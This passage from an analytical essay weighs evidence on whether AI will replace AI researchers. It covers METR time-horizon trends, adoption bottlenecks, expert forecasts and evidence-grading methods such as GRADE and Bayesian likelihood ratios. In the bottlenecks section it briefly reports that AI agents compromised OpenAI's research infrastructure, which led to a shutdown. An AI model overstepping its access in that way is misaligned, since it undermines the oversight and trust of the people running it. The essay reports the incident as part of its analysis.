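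Several well-known objections change these dates without changing the conclusion. Marcus rightly objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar. Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours at 80% success, which makes *k* about 1, and it would be only about ten minutes at 99% if the same curve held at the extremes. But METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so requiring 80% success delays the dates by two doublings, or 8 to 14 months.

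In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks are unlike real work because few have penalties for mistakes and none involves working with anyone else. If these faults make every horizon ten times too long, the predicted date for reaching any given horizon moves later by the time it takes for a little over three doublings. Only a fault that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend.

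Naam thinks agents doing real research are falling further behind METR's trend. The tasks that agents complete reliably inside OpenAI are far shorter than the trend would predict, and their length also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer. Part of the gap may exist because researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Four months is also a short time to judge a trend. But OpenAI's tasks are real research, so this objection is more serious than the one about the low bar.

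The second premise fails if the curve flattens. Growth that approaches a ceiling follows an S-curve, which looks exponential early on. In the simplest version, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, a doubling time that started at 4 months would be only about 4.4 months. METR's intervals are too wide to detect that change, so a horizon of 16 hours is compatible with a ceiling of 160 hours or with no ceiling. METR declines to fit an S-curve because it sees no slowdown and because tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Those are good reasons not to predict a particular ceiling, but they don't make a ceiling unlikely.

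Growth may also slow because companies can't keep multiplying the share of their chips they use for reinforcement learning, which trains models on tasks with graded answers. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributes the faster pace to this method. A company that uses 1% of its chips for it can increase that tenfold quite easily, but one that uses half can't. The analysis therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, though its median forecast was still three years until AI reaches general human ability.

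Anthropic describes a future in which the trend stalls. The judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more data and computing power, and further progress might require a new idea, such as a replacement for the basic design that all leading models share. Shortages of chips or electricity could also stop the trend. Anthropic thinks this future is unlikely because every ability it can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has so far followed the same curve. This is some evidence against a stall, but the abilities that companies can measure are also the easiest to train.

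Research judgement is also the weak point of the premise that a research project is just a long task. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Even so, the ratings had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. Research judgement may be improving more slowly than coding, or nobody may yet have a good way to measure it. Anthropic suggests that research judgement may turn out like explaining jokes, which models did badly for a time and then learned. That could be right, but the argument relies on remembered cases, which are biased.

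A stall in the trend would only slightly support the claim that AI will never replace researchers. It would be evidence about today's methods, but the claim also covers methods nobody has thought of yet.

### Bottlenecks outside the model

Hinton's forecast about radiologists assumed that a job disappears once a machine can do its central task. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step can take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around them, about forty years after the first power stations. Laws and the need for reliability slow adoption further where errors are dangerous. Some knowledge also comes only from trying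 things in the world, which thinking cannot speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to end up supervising AI.

Scott Alexander replied for the group behind *AI 2027* that people have adopted chatbots far faster than this history suggests, often without waiting for their employers' approval. The bottleneck view is even harder to apply to AI companies, which build the tools, use them first and need few outside permissions. METR, quoted in the Indian Express, said it had seen no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Readers can't check this because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

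Researchers often name computing power as the main bottleneck. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five of them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, had replaced each employee at their company, providing 900 times as much mental work. Most said that the time needed to run experiments would then be the main limit, and they guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. These guesses correspond to elasticities of about 0.10 to 0.44 in the formula used earlier for Anthropic's progress.

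But in that scenario AI has already replaced everyone. A shortage of chips limits how much a company gains from replacing its researchers, but it does not make them necessary. Other bottlenecks, such as law, responsibility and distrust, could keep people in their jobs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release stayed paused for two weeks. A company with reason to distrust its AI may keep people in charge even if they slow the work down. That could delay replacement for a long time, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not argue that replacement will never happen.

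### What experts expect

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts of when AI might outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) expected it in 2047.

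These dates are for a much broader milestone than AI replacing researchers, although people may cite them as the experts' view of when that will happen. The slowest of all those occupations determines the date, so someone could expect AI to replace AI researchers in 2030 and still answer 2050. The question also assumes that the milestone will be reached, so the medians don't show how likely "never" is. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the advances described here.

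Interviews reveal more about people's reasons. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could improve itself recursively, although 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth.

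These numbers are not a representative poll of the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some by searching for papers on self-improving AI, and asked participants to recommend others. The split between companies and universities is also hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased models, and one recalled that the sceptical arguments of earlier years "just turned out to be false". But people with high expectations of AI are more likely to join these companies, which profit from such expectations. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crackpot. Each group has a reason to lean the way it does, so it is safer to conclude from their disagreement that the question is uncertain than to adopt either group's answer.

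OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI could miss this target or redefine it. It met its previous target, an AI research intern by September 2026, but by its own definition and measurements. The new target is good evidence that a well-funded company considers the goal worth pursuing, but weaker evidence that the goal is achievable by March 2028. OpenAI also describes the system as working "under human supervision", so it could fully meet its target and still need researchers.

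## How to weigh the kinds of evidence together

A trial, a company's records and a user's story about the same AI can give a reader three different impressions. Doctors have faced this problem for much longer, and they usually rank the evidence, with randomised trials first, observation without randomisation second and anecdotes last. This ranking puts METR's trials of programmers above the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which seems backwards if the question is whether AI can do research at all.

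### How GRADE moves evidence up and down

Raters who use GRADE, the most widely adopted system for judging evidence in medicine, start from this ranking and then adjust it. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high and other studies at low. Raters lower the level if the studies are probably biased, contradict each other, give imprecise results or don't match the question, or if other relevant studies seem to have gone unpublished.

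METR's first trial, in which AI made developers 19% slower, would start with a high rating, but raters would soon lower it when using the trial as evidence about today's AI. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives a close parallel. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19. Then the virus changed, and laboratory tests suggested that the antibodies no longer worked well against it. Although the trials were as well run as ever, an expert panel decided that they were now only very indirect evidence and recommended against the antibodies.

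Whether bias lowers the rating depends on its direction. In some malaria trials, doctors knew which patients were taking an extra drug, so they were more likely to blame it for any symptoms. The trials still found no clear increase in side effects, which makes it more believable that the drug causes few. Similarly, the clearest biases in METR's second trial made AI look less useful, so they are no reason to doubt that it saved time. Raters would still lower that trial's rating for imprecision, because its intervals included the possibility that AI saved no time.

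Selective publication can change a conclusion. The US Food and Drug Administration judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials to be positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have found 48 of 51 in favour of the drugs. Guyatt and colleagues advise suspicion when the available studies are all small and industry ran most of them. Most records of AI doing AI research come from companies that sell AI, so they deserve similar suspicion.

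Raters also consider raising the rating of evidence from studies without randomisation by one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and by two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. Hidden differences between groups rarely produce effects that large. For example, babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which would justify raising the rating by one level.

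### Judging causes without a trial

In *The environment and disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill suggested nine things to consider when deciding whether an association between two things means that one causes the other: the association's strength, consistency, specificity and timing, whether larger doses have larger effects, plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experiments, and analogies. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, stress that Hill didn't mean these as a checklist. He wanted people to ask whether there was "any other answer equally, or more, likely than cause and effect".

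METR's finding that model scores at Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before is a good case for Hill's approach, because no trial can rerun the company's year without AI. On strength, Hill argued that any other explanation for the excess of lung cancer among smokers would have to be so closely tied to smoking that it should be easy to find. At Anthropic, another possible explanation is easy to find, because spending rose too. Timing also raises a doubt, because the people behind the gains Anthropic identified in April said that AI had given them no significant help. Unless they were mistaken, AI is a poor explanation for the earliest part of the acceleration.

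It would help to know whether teams that use more AI speed up more, but that could mislead as well. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but heavy smokers also drank more coffee. Similarly, teams that use the most AI may also have the most chips, which could explain why they speed up more.

Hill thought the strongest support for a causal claim might come from removing the suspected cause and seeing what happens. The export directive that cut developers off from Fable 5 did this by accident, but Hua's estimate of the effect was imprecise and did not cover Anthropic's own research. AI remains a likely cause of much of the acceleration, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence against cigarettes.

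### Parachutes and plain effects

In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, Smith and Pell (2003) searched the medical literature for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They suggested that the most radical advocates of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for one. The joke's serious point is that some effects are too obvious to need a trial.

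Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) replied by running the trial, which they reported in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*. They persuaded 23 people to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack. According to ENTtoday's *Do Parachutes Prevent Death, Major Traumatic Injury?*, nobody in either group was seriously hurt, because the aircraft were stationary and the average jump was 0.6 metres. Passengers flying at 9,000 metres, who would have needed a parachute, did not enrol. METR's second trial had a milder form of the same problem, since the developers who expected most from AI refused to work without it.

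But anyone can call a favourite treatment a parachute. Doctors have done this many times since 2003, and some of those treatments later failed in trials. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) therefore proposed a rule of thumb that an effect is probably real, even without a trial, if chance would produce it less than 1% of the time and the success rate during treatment is more than ten times the rate before it.

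In one of their examples, a child had a bead stuck in one nostril for about two hours. The mother blew into the child's mouth with the other nostril closed, and the bead came out within ten seconds. Two hours contain 720 periods of ten seconds. If we count half a success in those two hours, to avoid dividing by zero, the ratio is 1/(0.5/720), or 1,440.

The same calculation works for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude took 41 days, and the problem had been open for 167 years, or about 1,490 times as long. The ratio is nearly 3,000. This estimate is crude, because mathematicians did not work on the problem steadily and OpenAI had just published a useful result, but the ratio would still be above ten if it were reduced a hundredfold. We can therefore conclude without a trial that AI made a difference, whether or not Claude also needed Alpöge.

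Most estimates of how much AI speeds people up are too small to pass this test. The large trial at Microsoft and other companies found a gain of 26%, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Glasziou and colleagues mention that non-randomised studies badly misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where the apparent effects were around twofold. Some Anthropic staff put their own gain at about 12 times, which is large enough to pass, but the rule applies to measured results, not to people's impressions of their own speed. Claims about uplift therefore need trials much more than claims about capability do.

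### One ranking or a match

Some researchers want to match evidence to the question instead of ranking it. *What Constitutes Good Evidence for Public Health and Social Policy Making* (Parkhurst and Abeysinghe, 2014) collects warnings against relying only on rankings, because policy raises social, political and economic questions that clinical trials were not designed to answer. *Evidence, hierarchies, and typologies* (Petticrew and Roberts, 2003) proposes a matrix that pairs each kind of question with suitable kinds of research.

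Even GRADE makes an exception to its ranking that supports this view. Researchers can learn how often a colonoscopy perforates the bowel by following only patients who had one, because perforations almost never happen to anyone else within a given month. Without a comparison group, a study of 97,000 such patients gave an estimate as reliable as a rigorous trial's. Working attacks on web browsers don't appear by themselves either, so if the record shows that Astra made one unaided, a control group would add no useful evidence.

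Matching also exposes tests that don't measure what they are meant to. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts tests of AI research by how strong a claim each can support, from "the output looks like research" to "this advances science". Most of the tests it classifies can show only that a model did a defined task correctly, and none can show that the work advances science. In one test, a model was supposed to discover hypotheses in scientific data. It scored 12.1 with the data and 11.5 without, so the score mostly reflected what the model could guess from the question.

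The best argument for a ranking is that it is hard to manipulate. If everyone can decide which evidence suits the question, a company can call its staff survey the appropriate method, and a sceptic can say the same of a list of silly answers. Petticrew and Roberts themselves warn against dropping the ranking with nothing to replace it. GRADE's raters already mark down studies that don't match the question, as its defenders can point out, but GRADE was designed to estimate the effects of treatments, and the project claim is not about an effect.

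It makes sense to match first and rank second. A reader should set aside any evidence that could not bear on the claim, however rigorous it is, and then prefer the better-designed studies among the rest. The table gives the most that a good example of each kind could establish:

| Evidence | Task claim | Project claim | Staff claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | Could refute it, if others can check the result and the record of help | Could refute it, if the AI also chose the question and judged the results | Almost nothing, because one case is not a laboratory's output |
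| Documented practice | Could refute it and give a success rate for the tasks that staff delegate | Could refute it, if the logs contain a whole project that nobody directed | Could refute it, if progress held up while the researchers did other work |
| System card | Could refute it with long, unaided runs that people checked for cheating | Could refute it with a full record, the number of attempts and outside reviews | Mostly the company's opinion |
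| Comparison test | Could refute it and compare AI with people | The best evidence either way, if reviewers judge whole projects blind | Could identify abilities that AI lacks, but not how much a laboratory would slow down |
| Randomised trial | Could give a success rate, if AI does some tasks alone | Could show whether people improve the results, if AI does some projects alone | Could test it directly, if chance decides which teams hand over all their work |

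The entries for trials assume that AI does some of the work alone, but hardly any trial has had it do so. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. If AI alone did as well as people with AI, the people would have added nothing measurable to those tasks.

Records of practice don't show whether staff understand the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI report many figures on automation but none on staff understanding. If staff approve code they don't understand, their names in the records are poor evidence that the work needs them.

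### Three surveys that count for less than two

Suppose three companies survey their staff, and all three surveys find that AI greatly increases output. Each survey had a 90% chance of this result if the uplift is large and 30% if it isn't. (All probabilities from here on are illustrative.) Each survey then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and together they seem to have a ratio of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Someone who started out 50% confident that the uplift is large would end up 96% confident.

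That multiplication is valid only if the surveys go wrong independently. METR's first trial suggests they may not, because developers felt faster while they were slower, and that mistake could affect staff at every company. Let *a* be the chance that a shared bias makes all the surveys positive regardless. Let *p* be the chance that unbiased surveys would all be positive if the uplift is large, and *q* the same chance if it is not. Then:

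*likelihood ratio* = [*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*] / [*a* + (1 − *a*)*q*]

If *a* is 0.5, *p* is 0.9³ (0.729), and *q* is 0.3³ (0.027), the ratio is 0.8645/0.5135, or about 1.7. That moves the person who started at 50% to only 63%, a smaller change than one unbiased survey would have produced.

More surveys of the same kind would not help. If ten out of ten were positive, the ratio would fall to about 1.3. Even if the uplift were large, ten unbiased surveys would all be positive only 35% of the time, so unanimous results would start to suggest the bias.

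Hill argued in 1965 that repeating the same form of inquiry often adds little, and he put "a good deal of weight upon similar results reached in quite different ways". METR's measurements of model scores don't depend on how fast people feel they are working, so they add more to a staff survey than a second survey would. Several newspaper articles about those measurements add no further evidence, since they all rely on the same report.

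### The project claim from start to finish

We need an exact version of the project claim before we can weigh evidence on it. Suppose the claim is that in December 2026 no AI system, released or not, can take a field and a computing budget and, without human help, produce a paper good enough for a leading conference at least one time in ten.

A starting probability should rest on information that will not be counted again as later evidence. Zochi's paper got into a leading conference with some human help. This suggests that AI was close to producing such a paper on its own in 2025, but help at the right moment can matter a great deal, so even odds seem a reasonable starting point.

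Now take one item of each kind and ask how probable it would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

- **Anecdote:** The Riemann proof is more probable if AI can run whole projects, say 50% against 20%. But if Alpöge supplied exactly what AI lacks, the proof could have appeared either way.
- **Documented practice:** In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of tasks of four to eight hours on their own. Say that such a low rate is 80% likely if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. Staff chose the tasks, however, so this selection could have produced a low rate in any case.
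- **System card:** In April, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview struggled with vague, week-long work. Say 90% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false.
- **Comparison test:** Experts rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations. The collaborators' own forecast would make two rejections about 49% likely, but the low scores and repeated mistakes were less expected than that. Say 90% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false.
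- **Randomised trial:** METR's second trial compared people with and without AI. Its result is about equally likely whether or not AI can run a project alone, so the ratio is 1.

The card and the shadow evaluations belong together because both rely mainly on Claude models that are months old. Older systems might have failed even if December's systems would succeed, which would explain both results. The pair therefore gets a single discount, making the joint probability of the two results 81% if the claim is true and 9% if it is false.

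The formula for the surveys can handle all these discounts, with *a* as the chance that age, selection or human help would have produced the observation anyway. A middle reader sets *a* at 0.5 throughout. A sceptic thinks that the old failures still apply and that Alpöge was essential, and so uses 0.2 for the failures and 0.8 for the proof. A believer does the opposite. Ratios above 1 favour the claim that AI can't do it:

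| Evidence | No discount | Middle reader | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann proof | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| OpenAI's October records | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.07 |
| Mythos Preview card and shadow evaluations | 9.00 | 1.66 | 3.12 | 1.18 |
| METR's second trial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All together | 5.8 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.75 |
| Probability of the claim, starting from 50% | 85% | 61% | 80% | 43% |

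Taken at face value, the evidence makes the project claim look fairly safe to accept, but after discounting, it barely changes the middle reader's view. The trial, which the traditional ranking puts first, doesn't change any reader's view.

But sceptics and believers rarely start from even odds. If the sceptic starts at 80% and the believer at 20%, they end at 94% and 16%. The same evidence has pushed them further apart, although apart from their starting points they disagree only about how much to discount. A new test could settle that disagreement, which further argument over the old results is unlikely to do.

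Suppose a laboratory gives a current system ten fields and ten budgets, and reviewers judge the papers without knowing who wrote them. A system that just meets the one-in-ten standard would have a 65% chance of producing at least one good enough paper. Suppose also that careful reviewing keeps the chance of a false success at 5%. One success would then lower the sceptic's probability that the system falls short of the standard from 94% to 56%, while ten failures would raise the believer's from 16% to 34%. Each would still think their original view more likely than not, but with much less confidence.

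### A procedure for readers

1. Write the claim down with its date, the systems it covers, the help it allows and the standard for success.
2. Before looking at new evidence, write down which result would change your mind and roughly what probability you would then give the claim. If no result would, more evidence can't help you.
3. Set aside evidence that could not bear on the claim, however good the study.
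4. For each remaining item, estimate how probable it would be if the claim were true and if it were false.
5. Ask whether age, selection or human help would have produced the item anyway, and treat items with the same weakness as a group.
6. Combine the ratios, then repeat the calculation with the assumptions of someone who disagrees with you. If the answer changes a lot, look for a test of the assumption that changed it most.
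7. When the result arrives, compare it with what you wrote in step 2 before you read anyone's explanation of why it doesn't count.
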